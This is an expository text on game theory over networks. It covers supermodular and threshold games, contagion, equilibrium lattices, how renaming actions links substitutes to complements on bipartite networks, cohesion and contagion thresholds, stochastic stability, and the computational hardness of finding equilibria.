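In the two middle equilibria, each active player has more than 60% of their neighbours inside the active group. Neither equilibrium is above the other. Swapping players 4 and 5 with players 6 and 1 leaves the network unchanged but turns one equilibrium into the other, so neither can be the least or the greatest. The least and greatest equilibria are each unique, so such a swap cannot change them, and players in interchangeable positions must take the same action as one another in each. In the best-shot game, by contrast, two linked players in identical positions never both contribute in a pure equilibrium.

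Neary studies two restricted forms of best-response dynamics. In contagion up, players may only start acting, and in contagion down, they may only stop. From any starting point, each process ends after at most n changes, and the order of moves does not affect where it ends. The end point need not be an equilibrium, because some players may still want to move in the other direction.

For any two equilibria, running contagion up from the players who act in at least one of them leads to their join, the lowest equilibrium above both. Running contagion down from the players who act in both leads to their meet, the highest equilibrium below both.

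On the tree, everybody acts in at least one of the two middle equilibria, so their join is the equilibrium in which everybody acts. Only players 2 and 3 act in both. If only they act, player 2 has one active neighbour out of three and stops, and then player 3 stops too, so the meet is the equilibrium in which nobody acts.

In 2007 Federico Echenique used a similar upward process to find all the pure equilibria, and *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) describes his method for network games. After the method reaches one equilibrium, it forces a player to choose a higher action, lets the others respond, and checks whether the forced player wants to go back. On the tree, forcing player 4 to act makes player 5 follow, but player 4 would rather stop. Forcing player 2 as well makes player 3 follow, and then all four want to continue.

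Finding every equilibrium can still take a very long time, because there may be exponentially many. If n players are linked in separate pairs, and one active neighbour is enough to make a player active, the game has 2^(n/2) equilibria, as many as the best-shot game on the same network.

### Which equilibria players can reach

Neary also uses contagion to find the lowest and highest equilibria that players can reach if they revise one at a time and in either direction. Running contagion down and then up gives the lowest, and running it up and then down gives the highest.

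Suppose players 2, 4, 5 and 6 are active on the tree. Player 6 wants to stop because player 1 is inactive, while players 1 and 3 want to start because their only neighbours are active. The table shows the range of equilibria from this starting point and after each of the three possible first moves.

| Active players | Lowest reachable equilibrium | Highest reachable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 6 | Nobody | Everybody |
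| 2, 4, 5 (player 6 stops) | Nobody | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 (player 3 starts) | 2, 3, 4, 5 | Everybody |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 (player 1 starts) | Everybody | Everybody |

Everybody ends up acting if player 1 moves first, but that outcome is no longer possible if player 6 does. Neary proved that best responses can only narrow the range, even if several players revise at once. The result holds even when play never settles down. On the one-way cycle of three, for instance, the next player can copy the one active player, who then stops, so activity travels round the cycle forever.

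Players may be unable to reach an equilibrium even if it lies within the range. From the starting point in the table's first row, they can't reach the equilibrium in which players 1, 2, 3 and 6 act. Player 4 would have to stop, which requires player 2 to stop first, and player 2 stops only if players 3 and 6 are both inactive. None of these three can then restart, because players 3 and 6 each need player 2 to be active, and player 2 needs at least one of them to be active.

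### Which equilibria are stable

If a supermodular game with continuous payoffs has only one equilibrium, best-response dynamics converge to it from every starting point. If it has several, they cannot converge to the same one from every starting point, but some equilibria may still be locally stable, meaning that play returns to them after a small disturbance. *On the Existence of Stable Equilibria in Monotone Games* proves that a locally stable equilibrium exists under general conditions. Some games have none. For example, if two players each want to match the other's effort exactly, every pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium, and a small change can move the players from one to another with no tendency to return.

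On Neary's tree, no player is indifferent, so slight doubts about what others will do don't change anyone's choice. A player who switches by mistake can have a larger effect. If nobody is acting and one player starts by mistake, at most one other player follows. The player who started then wants to stop, so the players always return to the equilibrium in which nobody acts.

A single mistake can upset each of the other three equilibria. If everybody acts and player 1 stops by mistake, player 6 may stop too, which leaves only players 2, 3, 4 and 5 acting. If player 5 also stops by mistake, players 4, 2 and 3 can follow until nobody acts. Leaving the equilibrium where nobody acts takes at least two mistakes, such as players 1 and 2 both starting to act.

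Mixed equilibria are fragile for a different reason. In a linked pair, acting might give a player a net payoff of 0.5 if the other acts and −0.5 otherwise, while not acting gives 0. If each acts half the time, both are indifferent, so this is an equilibrium. But if each believes that the other acts 51% of the time, acting is strictly better, so both act. Seeing this, each becomes more confident that the other will act, and they never return to randomising.

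Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that players respond to their current beliefs without trying to influence later play, and that players do not lower their expectations after seeing actions at least as high as any they thought possible.

The theorem requires a strict form of complements, in which a higher action by any other player raises the gain from going higher. A game on a network meets this condition only if every player is linked to every other. But in threshold games without ties, the same reasoning works on any network. If none of a player's neighbours randomised, that player would not be indifferent, so anyone who randomises must have a neighbour who does too. A small rise in how much everyone expects others to act then makes all the randomising players act.

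Every mixed equilibrium lies between the least and greatest pure equilibria. In *Mixed equilibria in games of strategic complementarities*, Echenique (2003) showed that when each player chooses a single number, the pure and mixed equilibria together form a complete lattice whose least and greatest members are pure. This approach fails when actions have several components, because the mixed strategies may not form a lattice. In *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, Che, Kim and Kojima (2026) extended Tarski's theorem to a weaker kind of order, which lets them study how mixed equilibria change with the payoffs when actions have several components.

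### What happens when players gain links

If players respond to the number of active neighbours, adding a link cannot lower the least or greatest equilibrium. Whatever the others do, each player has at least as many active neighbours as before. Everyone who started in the upward process on the old network therefore also starts on the new one. In the old greatest equilibrium, the new link gives nobody a reason to stop, and any further players who start lead to an equilibrium at least as high.

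Milgrom and Roberts proved more generally that making higher actions more attractive to each player raises the smallest and largest equilibria or leaves them unchanged. The proof in Yildiz's lecture notes, *Supermodularity*, compares repeated best responses before and after the change and shows that the second sequence is never below the first.

In the star where players need two active neighbours to act, linking two leaves creates a triangle with the hub, so each of these three players has two neighbours in the triangle. Nobody acts in the least equilibrium still, but there is now a second equilibrium in which these three act.

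The result can fail if players respond to the share of active neighbours. Suppose A always acts, C never acts, and B acts if more than 60% of its neighbours do. If B is linked only to A, the share is 100% and B acts. Adding a link between B and C lowers the share to 50%, so B stops. The game has a single equilibrium both before and after the link is added, and the new one is lower.

If all players have the same threshold, as on Neary's tree, everybody acting and nobody acting both remain equilibria when links are added, but the equilibria between them can disappear. For example, if players 2, 3, 4 and 5 are active and a new link joins players 1 and 5, only half of player 5's neighbours are active. Player 5 stops, players 4, 2 and 3 follow, and nobody acts.

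### The cost of finding an equilibrium when there are many actions

If each of n players chooses from L levels, the upward process takes at most n(L − 1) changes. That number is manageable unless L is very large, as it can be when players choose amounts to many decimal places. A computer needs about log L binary digits to store one of L levels, so computer scientists call a method fast only if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of log L and the number of players.

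Binary search finds a fixed point quickly when there is only a single number. It applies f to the middle level. If the result is higher, there is a fixed point in the upper half, and if it is lower, there is one in the lower half. A million levels take about 20 steps. For a list of k numbers, Chuangyin Dang, Qi Qi and Yinyu Ye used binary search on one number and, at each step, solved the problem for the other k − 1. This takes about (log L)^k steps, which grows very quickly with k.

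Etessami and colleagues showed that finding a pure equilibrium of a supermodular game is essentially as hard as finding a fixed point of a monotone function. Given such a function f, they construct a game in which two players each choose a list of k numbers, x and y. The first player wants x to equal y, and the second wants y to equal f(x). In equilibrium, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point. A similar construction uses 2k players who each choose one number.

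Finding the least or greatest equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players who each choose one number. The proof assigns a number to every candidate solution of a logical formula, and adds one extra number at the top. It then defines a function that leaves a number unchanged if its candidate satisfies the formula and otherwise raises it by 1. The top number always stays the same. The least fixed point is therefore below the top exactly when the formula has a solution.

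The difficulty of finding any fixed point was much less clear until 2026. Difficulty is usually measured by how many times a method must evaluate f, ignoring all other computation. Etessami and colleagues had shown that lists of two numbers require about (log L)² evaluations. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *The Mystery Deepens*, found a method that needs no more than this for four numbers. In October, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, greatly narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for longer lists. Zólomy (2026), in *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is Ω(log³ n)-Hard*, then settled the case of six numbers for methods that do not randomise. These results give the following bounds for such methods, up to constant factors.

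| Numbers in the list | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | log L |
| 2 to 4 | (log L)² |
| 5 | Between (log L)² and (log L)³ |
| 6 to 10 | (log L)³ |

For longer lists, the power of log L grows in proportion to log k rather than k. This is a large improvement on (log L)^k, but it still rules out a fast method that works only by evaluating f. The new method's bound also includes a factor of 5^k, which is 15,625 for six numbers, so the simple upward process may be quicker unless L is very large.

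A method that examines the formula for f, instead of only evaluating it, might avoid these limits, but there is strong evidence that no such method is fast either. In *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026) showed that a fast method would disprove each of several assumptions that certain problems are hard, including some that cryptographers use to argue that their systems are secure.

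## When renaming actions turns one kind of game into the other

As in the arms race described earlier, whether actions are complements can depend on how a model orders them. In the best-shot game, each of two linked players wants to do the opposite of the other, so contributions are substitutes. Suppose we label contributing 1 and free riding 0 for player 1, but reverse the labels for player 2. Each player now wants to choose the same number as the other, so their actions are complements, although their options and payoffs haven't changed.

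Economists have long renamed actions this way for two firms that compete by choosing quantities. Vives and Vravosinos explain that the game becomes supermodular if one firm's action is defined as the negative of its quantity. Milgrom and Roberts also reverse one firm's action in a game between two firms exploring for oil, where early drilling by one makes the other want to wait for the results.

With more than two players, the renaming has to work on every link at once. In October 2026, Neary proved that this is possible exactly when the network is bipartite, meaning the players can be split into two groups with no links inside either group.

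### One link at a time

Let u(x, y) be player i's payoff when i chooses x and a neighbour j chooses y, while i's other neighbours don't change their actions. The effect of j's action on i's incentive to choose 1 is

[u(1, 1) − u(0, 1)] − [u(1, 0) − u(0, 0)].

Let u(x, y) be player i's payoff when i plays x and a linked player j plays y, where each action is 0 or 1. The difference [u(1, 1) − u(0, 1)] − [u(1, 0) − u(0, 0)] measures how i's gain from switching from 0 to 1 changes when j makes the same switch. It is never negative with complements and never positive with substitutes. For two linked players in the best-shot game, where contributing costs c and each player receives 1 if either contributes, the difference is −c − (1 − c) = −1. Renaming i's actions swaps the two payoffs inside each bracket, and renaming j's actions swaps the two brackets. Each renaming reverses the sign, so renaming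 both players' actions leaves it unchanged.

To turn substitutes into complements, we therefore have to rename the actions of exactly one player on every link. On a bipartite network, we can do this by renaming the actions of everyone on one side. This is impossible on a triangle, because if we rename player 1's actions, we must keep player 2's and rename player 3's, but players 1 and 3 are also linked. The same problem arises on any cycle with an odd number of players, because renamed and unrenamed players would have to alternate around it. Every network that is not bipartite contains such a cycle, so no renaming works there.

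This is why the renaming that works for two firms fails for three firms that all compete with one another. Renaming still works with more than two actions if each player's actions run from lowest to highest, because reversing the order for everyone on one side of a bipartite network has the same effect as swapping the names of two actions. The method therefore also covers the public goods game with continuous effort.

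### When every game of substitutes has an equilibrium

Renaming actions neither creates nor destroys equilibria. Supermodular games always have a pure equilibrium, so every two-action game of substitutes on a bipartite network has one too, even if one neighbour affects the other more strongly than the reverse. Neary's second theorem shows that on any network that is not bipartite, some two-action game of substitutes has no pure equilibrium.

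A triangle shows how to build such a game. Number the players around it, and let not acting give 0 and acting give

1.5 − 2 × (1 if the previous player acts) − 1 × (1 if the next player acts).

Acting gives a player at least 0.5 if the previous player does not act, and at most −0.5 if the previous player does. Each player therefore wants to do the opposite of the previous one, whatever the next one does, but all three players cannot do this at once. On a larger network, Neary gives similar payoffs to the players on an odd cycle and sets everyone else's payoff from acting so low that they never act.

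The best-shot game has a pure equilibrium on every network with two-way links, including the triangle. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that some game of substitutes on the triangle has no equilibrium. In the best-shot game, linked players affect each other in the same way, so the game has a potential and hence an equilibrium. The example above lacks this symmetry because each player responds twice as strongly to the previous player as to the next.

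The best-shot game can lack an equilibrium when some links run only one way. Huang and colleagues cite a 1980 result by Pierre Duchet that an equilibrium exists if every odd directed cycle contains at least two links that also run in reverse. A network with only two-way links always meets this condition.

### The order of best-shot equilibria

The six-player tree of the previous section has links 1–6, 6–2, 2–3, 2–4 and 4–5. It is bipartite, with players 1, 2 and 5 on one side and players 3, 4 and 6 on the other. Suppose its players now play the best-shot game, and we rename the actions of the second side so that "acting" means contributing for players 1, 2 and 5, and free riding for players 3, 4 and 6.

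A player on the first side contributes only if no neighbour does, so after the renaming this player acts only if all neighbours act. A player on the second side free rides if at least one neighbour contributes, so after the renaming this player acts if at least one neighbour acts. These are the rules of a threshold game in which the two sides have different thresholds.

There are five equilibria. If player 2 contributes, players 3, 4 and 6 free ride, so players 1 and 5 have to contribute. If player 2 does not contribute, player 3 must, along with one of players 1 and 6 and one of players 4 and 5.

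| Contributors | Players who act after the renaming |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | Everybody |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1, 4, 5, 6 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1, 6 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 4, 5 |
| 3, 4, 6 | Nobody |

The equilibria with contributor sets {1, 3, 4} and {3, 5, 6} are not comparable. In every other pair, the equilibrium in the higher row of the table is also higher in the order. Moving up the order adds contributors on the first side and removes them from the second.

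In the join of the two incomparable equilibria, the contributors are the first-side players who contribute in at least one of them (1 and 5) and the second-side players who contribute in both (3). This join is the equilibrium just above the two.

This shortcut always works for equilibria with the most contributors, and all five equilibria here are of that kind. *A Canonical m-Atomic Decomposition of Bipartite Graphs via a Grid Model* (2026) notes the long-known result that the maximum independent sets of a bipartite network form a lattice. When players' only mistakes are to stop contributing, these sets are the stochastically stable equilibria, which therefore also form a lattice on a bipartite network.

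For other equilibria, the shortcut can leave a player without the good. On a line of five players, players 1 and 4 contribute in one equilibrium and players 2 and 5 in another. If players 1, 3 and 5 are the first side, the shortcut selects only players 1 and 5, which leaves player 3 without the good. Player 3 then starts contributing, and the join is the equilibrium in which players 1, 3 and 5 contribute.

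On any bipartite network where everyone has a neighbour, the renamed game's greatest and least equilibria are the one where everybody acts and the one where nobody acts. In the original game, these are the two equilibria in which one whole side contributes and the other free rides. The bounds that supermodular games place on learning and rational choice therefore rule out nothing here. The renaming may be more useful for computation, since Neary suggests that Echenique's method, which finds all the equilibria of a supermodular game, could also be used on games of substitutes.

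### Why the order does not rank welfare

In a supermodular game with positive externalities, every player likes the greatest equilibrium at least as much as any other. The best-shot game has positive externalities, but renaming the second side's actions reverses that side's effect on the first. In the renamed game, a second-side player acts by ceasing to contribute, which can only hurt the first side. A first-side player still acts by contributing, which can only help the second side.

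Milgrom and Roberts showed that when some players gain from others' higher actions and the rest lose from them, the best equilibrium for one group is the worst for the other. In the greatest equilibrium here, everyone on the first side gets 1 − c and everyone on the second gets 1. In the least equilibrium, the two sides swap payoffs.

On the star with four leaves, if the hub is the first side, it contributes alone in the greatest equilibrium, at a total cost of c, and only the leaves contribute in the least equilibrium, at a total cost of 4c. If the leaves are the first side instead, the order reverses and the greatest equilibrium costs 4c, even though renaming actions doesn't change the welfare of either equilibrium.

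The extreme equilibria need not be the cheapest or the most expensive either. The table gives the number of contributors on four bipartite networks.

| Network | Two extreme equilibria | Fewest in any equilibrium | Most in any equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star with four leaves | 1 and 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Six-player tree | 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Line of six | 3 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Two five-leaf stars with linked hubs | 6 and 6 | 6 | 10 |

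On the line of six, the equilibrium with the fewest contributors, in which players 2 and 5 contribute, lies between the extremes. On the linked stars, the equilibrium with the most contributors, in which all ten leaves contribute, also lies between the extremes.

Vives and Vravosinos point out more generally that, in most games, a modeller who already knows the equilibria can order the actions so that the game has strategic complements. This is of little practical use, and complements in this weak sense predict little without further structure.

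### Positive and negative links

A person may want to match friends and differ from rivals, so that one network contains both complements and substitutes. Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2025), in *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions*, give each link a positive or negative weight. Player i chooses xᵢ = 1 or xᵢ = −1 and gets

hᵢxᵢ + xᵢ × (sum of Wᵢⱼxⱼ over the neighbours j),

where hᵢ is i's own leaning towards one action and Wᵢⱼ is the weight that i puts on j. If Wᵢⱼ is positive, i gains from matching j, and if it is negative, i gains from differing.

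The game is supermodular exactly when no weight is negative. Renaming actions can remove all negative weights if and only if the network is structurally balanced, which means that the players can be split into two groups with no negative links inside a group and no positive links between the groups. Renaming one group's actions makes every negative link positive. For example, a network of two friends with a common rival is balanced, but one of three mutual rivals is not. If all links are negative, the network is balanced exactly when it is bipartite, as in Neary's theorem. Neary's result covers more general payoffs, however, because it does not require the effects of different neighbours to be additive.

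Even an unbalanced network has a pure equilibrium if each link has the same weight in both directions, because the game then has a potential whatever the signs of the links. For example, three mutual rivals can be in equilibrium with two choosing one action and the third choosing the other.

Vanelli and colleagues also show that a balanced group can hold its position inside an unbalanced network. If no player has a leaning of their own, two conditions are sufficient: at least half of the weight of each member's links stays inside the group, and the remaining players have an equilibrium among themselves once the group's actions are fixed. The second condition always holds if links among the remaining players are balanced or have equal weights in both directions.

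Even when an equilibrium exists, players may still fail to reach it. In one of the paper's examples, seven of eight players want to match those they respond to, and the eighth wants to differ. The game has two equilibria, and in both the seven agree. But two groups of three respond only to their own members. If everyone in one group starts with one action and everyone in the other group starts with the opposite action, neither group ever changes, and the other two players never settle.

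### Conformists and rebels

Renaming actions cannot make a game supermodular when one player wants to match a neighbour who wants to differ. The link between them has a positive effect in one direction and a negative effect in the other. Renaming one player's actions reverses both signs, so they remain opposite. If the two players have no other neighbours, one of them always wants to switch.

Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, study populations that contain such links. Their players choose between two actions, and each player's payoff is a sum over links, with values that can differ from player to player. They show that any such game can be described using three types of player: conformists, who follow the majority of their neighbours; rebels, who join the minority; and stubborn players, who never change. Extra stubborn neighbours account for differences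 in thresholds. For instance, a best-shot player with d neighbours behaves like a rebel with d − 1 extra neighbours who always contribute. The hub of the four-leaf star would have three of these extra neighbours, so one contributing leaf puts contributors in the majority and makes the hub free ride.

A pure equilibrium exists if no conformist is linked to a rebel. It also exists if, for one of the two actions, at least half of each conformist's neighbours are conformists or players stubbornly committed to that action. All the conformists can then choose that action without wanting to change, whatever the rebels do. The rebels are left playing a game of substitutes that has a potential, and therefore a pure equilibrium.

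On large random networks where players have few links and types are assigned at random, there is almost surely no pure equilibrium. The proof uses a rebel with exactly three neighbours: two stubborn players who take opposite actions, and a conformist with no other neighbours. The stubborn players' effects on the rebel cancel out, so the rebel wants to differ from the conformist while the conformist wants to match the rebel, and one of them always wants to switch. A large enough network almost surely contains such a group. One such pair is enough to rule out a pure equilibrium, so the theorem does not imply that most players keep changing.

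Cao and colleagues therefore also approximate how the shares of players choosing each action change over time. In this approximation, the shares can cycle forever only if the number of conformist–rebel links is greater than 2√(AB), where A is the number of links between conformists and B is the number between rebels.

A bipartite network guarantees an equilibrium when all actions are substitutes, but it can make an equilibrium harder to reach in a mixed population. In *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games*, Pei, Cao and Zhang (2026) put conformists on one side and rebels on the other and let everyone choose among m actions. They prove that an equilibrium requires each player's neighbours to be evenly spread over the m actions, so every player's number of neighbours must be a multiple of m.

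The proof relies on counting the links whose two players choose the same action. A conformist picks the most common action among its neighbours and so matches at least 1/m of them, while a rebel picks the least common action and matches at most 1/m. Every link joins a conformist to a rebel, so summing over conformists shows that at least 1/m of all links match, and summing over rebels shows that at most 1/m do. The share is therefore exactly 1/m, which is possible only if every player's neighbours are evenly spread across the m actions.

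With two actions, a pure equilibrium therefore requires every player to have an even number of neighbours. A tree always has players with only one neighbour, so the six-player tree has no pure equilibrium if one side consists of conformists and the other of rebels. A four-player cycle does have a pure equilibrium, in which the two conformists choose different actions and so do the two rebels.

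## How tightly knit groups stop or carry the spread of an action

In a threshold game, a player acts once enough neighbours do. How far an action spreads, and whether it lasts, depends largely on how many of the players' links stay inside their own group. In one small network, for example, a single link joins two groups of four players, and each player is also linked to everyone else in their own group. The two players at the ends of the joining link, the connectors, have four neighbours each, and the other six have three.

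### When players need a number of active neighbours

Suppose each player acts when at least t neighbours do. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) gives the example of learning to play bridge, which might be worthwhile only if at least three friends play.

We find the greatest equilibrium by deleting every player who has fewer than t neighbours. This may leave others with fewer than t, so we repeat the deletion until everyone left has at least t remaining neighbours. The remaining players form the t-core. *Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024) traces the idea to a 1983 article by Stephen Seidman and credits *Networks, Markets, and Inequality* (Gagnon and Goyal, 2017) with introducing it to economics.

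The t-core is the greatest equilibrium because deleting players in this way is the same as starting with everybody active and letting players stop.

In the two groups of four, everyone has at least three neighbours, so everyone can act when t = 3. When t = 4, we delete the six players who have only three neighbours. Each connector's only remaining neighbour is then the other connector, so we delete both connectors too, and nobody can act.

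| Active neighbours needed | Who acts in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | Everybody or nobody |
| 2 or 3 | Everybody, either group alone, or nobody |
| 4 | Nobody |

A player can have many neighbours and still be outside the 2-core. The hub of a star with 100 leaves is outside it, as was the hub of the earlier four-leaf star. Every tree has an empty 2-core, because a tree always has players with at most one neighbour, and deleting them leaves a smaller tree, until no players remain.

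Langtry and colleagues let every player have a different threshold. The deletion procedure still works if we compare each player's remaining neighbours with that player's own threshold. They find the least equilibrium by applying the same procedure to inaction, which gives the largest group that can stay inactive together. In the earlier line of five, where player 1 always acts, players 3, 4 and 5 can stay inactive, so only players 1 and 2 act in the least equilibrium.

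If every threshold is positive, nobody acts in the least equilibrium, and players who start inactive and respond only to current actions stay inactive. But Langtry and colleagues show that players reach the greatest equilibrium if they each choose once, in any order, and anticipate how later players will respond. This result assumes that active neighbours always benefit a player and that indifferent players act.

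### Why a small change can reach everyone

On a cycle of 100 players with t = 2, everyone can act, because each player has exactly two neighbours. Removing one link leaves the two players at its ends with one neighbour each. They stop, then their neighbours stop, and so on until all 100 have stopped.

Langtry and colleagues point out that such effects do not fade with distance. Each player either switches completely or not at all, so a change continues at full strength until it stops. Only the number of players limits how far it can spread.

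In the best-shot game, one player's change of action never affects anyone more than two links away. In a threshold game, each player who stops gives their neighbours another reason to stop, so the players' responses alone do not limit how far stopping spreads.

The spread can end at the links between groups, however. Suppose everyone acts in the two groups of four with t = 3, and one player who is not a connector leaves. The rest of that group stops acting, because its members no longer have three active neighbours. The other group continues, since each of its members still has three active neighbours inside it.

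### Cohesion

Thresholds are often shares of neighbours rather than numbers. This happens when a player plays a coordination game with each neighbour and must choose the same action in every game. Suppose two linked players each get 1 − q from their link if both act, q if neither acts, and 0 if their actions differ. If a share s of a player's d neighbours act, acting gives the player ds(1 − q) and not acting gives d(1 − s)q. Acting is therefore at least as good when s is at least q. Below, indifferent players act.

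Morris (*Contagion*, 2000) defines the cohesion of a group as the smallest share of their neighbours that any of its members have inside the group. Each group of four has a cohesion of 3/4, because three of its connector's four neighbours are inside the group and the other members have all their neighbours inside.

If nobody in a group acts and its cohesion is above 1 − q, nobody in it will ever start, whatever the other players do. The first member to start would need at least a share q of their neighbours to be active, and those active neighbours would all have to be outside the group. But cohesion above 1 − q means that each member has less than a share q of their neighbours outside.

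Only tightly knit groups can block the spread of an action. Suppose some players, the seeds, always act, and others join when at least a share q of their neighbours are active. If the spread stops before everyone is active, each remaining player has less than a share q of active neighbours. More than a share 1 − q of each one's neighbours are therefore also among those remaining, so the remaining players form a group with a cohesion above 1 − q. *Optimal Targeting in Super-Modular Games* (2020) states that the seeds convert everyone exactly when no group outside them has a cohesion above 1 − q. Checking every group would take too long on a large network, but simulating the spread takes at most one change per player.

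Suppose the seeds are the first of the two groups of four. The second group has a cohesion of 3/4, so it blocks the action if q is above 1/4. If q is 1/4 or less, the second group's connector takes up the action, because one of its four neighbours is active. Each of the other three members then has one active neighbour out of three, so they take it up too.

The number of seeds needed can vary widely between networks. With 101 players and q = 1/2, one seed is enough on a cycle, because each player has two neighbours and acts once one of them does. A complete network needs 50 seeds, because each player has 100 neighbours and acts only once 50 of them do.

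### When two actions can coexist

A group can act while everyone else does not if the group's cohesion is at least q, which keeps its members active, and the cohesion of the rest is above 1 − q, which keeps them inactive. In the two groups of four, one group can act alone when q is above 1/4 and at most 3/4.

Morris proved that the two groups need not cover the whole network. If there are two separate groups, X with a cohesion of at least q and Y with a cohesion above 1 − q, some equilibrium has both actions. To find one, we start with only X active and let others join until nobody else wants to. The players are then in equilibrium, and both actions remain because members of X never want to stop and members of Y never want to start.

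For example, suppose q is 0.4 on an infinite square grid where each player has four neighbours. Four players in a two-by-two square can act indefinitely, because two of each player's four neighbours are active. The players next to the square don't join, because each has only one active neighbour.

Share and number thresholds give the same equilibria when everyone has the same number of neighbours. When the number of neighbours varies, *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* notes that some groups can sustain their own action only under a share threshold, and others only under a number threshold.

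### Spread through an infinite network

Morris asked when an action can spread from a finite group to an infinite population in which everyone has a limited number of neighbours. A network's contagion threshold is the highest value of q at which this is possible.

| Infinite network | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|
| Line | 1/2 |
| Square grid, four neighbours each | 1/4 |
| Square grid with diagonal links, eight neighbours each | 3/8 |
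| Line of fully linked groups of m players, each also linked to one player in each adjacent group | 1/(m + 1) |
| Hierarchy where everyone has m subordinates | 1/(m + 1) |

The threshold for the grid with four neighbours is 1/4, which follows from cohesion. We can draw a horizontal line above any finite starting group. Players just above the line have three of their four neighbours on their own side, so everyone above the line forms a group with a cohesion of 3/4, which blocks the action when q is above 1/4. When q is 1/4 or less, one active neighbour is enough, and the action spreads everywhere from any two linked players.

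No contagion threshold is above 1/2, so an action that players take only when more than half of their neighbours do can never spread from a finite group to everyone in an infinite network. The proof counts the links between active and inactive players, which are finite in number at the start. When a player joins, more than half of that player's neighbours are already active. The count loses the links to these neighbours and gains the links to the inactive ones, which are fewer, so it falls by at least one each time somebody joins. It cannot fall below zero, so the spread must stop.

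The spread is also limited in finite networks, for the same reason. If nobody has more than M neighbours, K seeds have at most MK links to other players, so at most MK others can join. In a city of a million people with no more than 20 friends each, 100 seeds could convert at most 2,000 others to an action that people take only if more than half of their friends do.

An action is risk-dominant if it has the higher expected payoff against a neighbour who is equally likely to choose either action. Acting is risk-dominant when q is below 1/2, so, apart from ties, only the risk-dominant action can spread from a finite group. But risk dominance does not guarantee that an action will spread, as the grid shows.

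Morris gives two conditions under which the contagion threshold is close to 1/2. The number of players within k steps of a group must grow more slowly than exponentially in k, and players far from the group must all have roughly the same share of their neighbours closer to it. The hierarchy fails the first condition because the action soon reaches people who have few links to one another. The grid in which each player has four neighbours fails the second because most players have two neighbours closer to the starting point, but those directly above, below or beside it have only one. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) relates slow growth to the idea that communities need relatively small boundaries to coordinate efficiently.

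An action can still spread widely when the number of players within reach grows exponentially. Morris gives the example of a line where each player is linked to the r nearest players on each side, with added links from a hierarchy in which each player has m subordinates. The contagion threshold of this network is at least r/(2r + m + 1), which is about 0.49 when r = 50 and m = 2.

According to *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* (2010), adding links can also help an action spread at first and then hinder it. An action cannot travel far when links are scarce, but players with many neighbours are hard to convert. If q, the share of neighbours who must be active, is 0.2, a player with five neighbours needs one active neighbour, while a player with fifty needs ten.

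### Random starting points

An action may begin with scattered individuals instead of one finite group. *Interactive contagion* shows that this makes a large difference when players interact only with their nearest neighbours. If each player has a positive probability, however small, of starting with the risk-dominant action, a large enough population ends up choosing it.

On the grid with q = 0.4, an active square cannot grow on its own, because each player beside it has only one active neighbour. If another active player is nearby, someone between them may have two active neighbours and become active. In a large enough grid, some clusters have enough scattered active players around them to keep growing.

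In the line of fully linked groups, two adjacent groups together have a cohesion of m/(m + 1), so they block the action whenever q is above 1/(m + 1). In an infinite population, some such pairs will start with nobody active and stay that way, so the action does not reach everyone. The grid has no comparable obstacle, because no finite group there has a cohesion above 1/2.

### Which action survives rare mistakes

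If players occasionally make mistakes, even a blocking group can switch. In 1993, Lawrence Blume studied a process in which players are less likely to make a mistake the more it lowers their payoff. Players revise their actions one at a time, and the odds of choosing one action over the other are e^(λg), where g is the first action's payoff minus the second's. A larger λ makes mistakes rarer.

The coordination game has a potential,

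P = (1 − q) × (links between active players) + q × (links between inactive players).

When a player switches, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In the long run, the probability of each pattern of actions is proportional to e^(λP). If two patterns differ only in one player's action and P is higher by g in the first, the first is e^(λg) times as likely as the second, and the player is also e^(λg) times as likely to choose the action that leads to it. Moves between the two patterns are therefore equally frequent in both directions, so these probabilities stay constant. As λ grows, the players spend almost all their time where P is highest.

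With L links, the potential P is L(1 − q) if everybody acts and Lq if nobody does. On a connected network, if only some people act, at least one link joins two people who chose differently and adds nothing to P, so P is below the larger of these two values. If q is below 1/2, the only stochastically stable outcome is therefore for everybody to act, whatever the network's shape.

If every mistake is equally likely, the network can affect which equilibria are stochastically stable. On a star, suppose that nobody acts and the hub starts by mistake. If the leaves revise first, they all follow, and the hub then wants to continue. A mistaken stop by the hub can undo this in the same way. One mistake is therefore enough to move between the two equilibria, and both are stochastically stable. In Blume's process, mistakes that lose more payoff are less likely. The hub loses more by abandoning the risk-dominant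 action than by switching to it, so only the equilibrium in which everyone takes that action is stochastically stable.

Bramoullé and Kranton note that when players have different preferences, different parts of the network may settle on different actions. In the two groups of four, suppose a player gets 1 for matching each neighbour and a bonus h for choosing a favourite action. One group prefers to act and the other prefers not to. The potential is the number of matched links plus the bonuses. It is 13 + 4h if everyone chooses the same action and 12 + 8h if each group chooses its favourite, so the groups stay different when h is above 1/4. If every member of one group were linked to every member of the other, h would have to be above 4.

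### How long the switch takes

Stochastic stability does not measure how long players take to leave the other equilibrium. Suppose 101 players start inactive, q is 0.4, everyone revises in every period, and each player makes a mistake 1% of the time. On a complete network, at least 40 players must act by mistake in the same period before the others want to join, and the chance of this is about 1 in 10^52 per period.

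On a cycle of 101 players, two neighbours who act by mistake at the same time are enough to start the spread. Each of the 101 neighbouring pairs does this with probability 1 in 10,000, so it happens about once every 100 periods. The action then spreads to one more player on each side per period and reaches everybody after about 50 more periods. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that players who interact on a line can switch to the risk-dominant action very quickly in this way.

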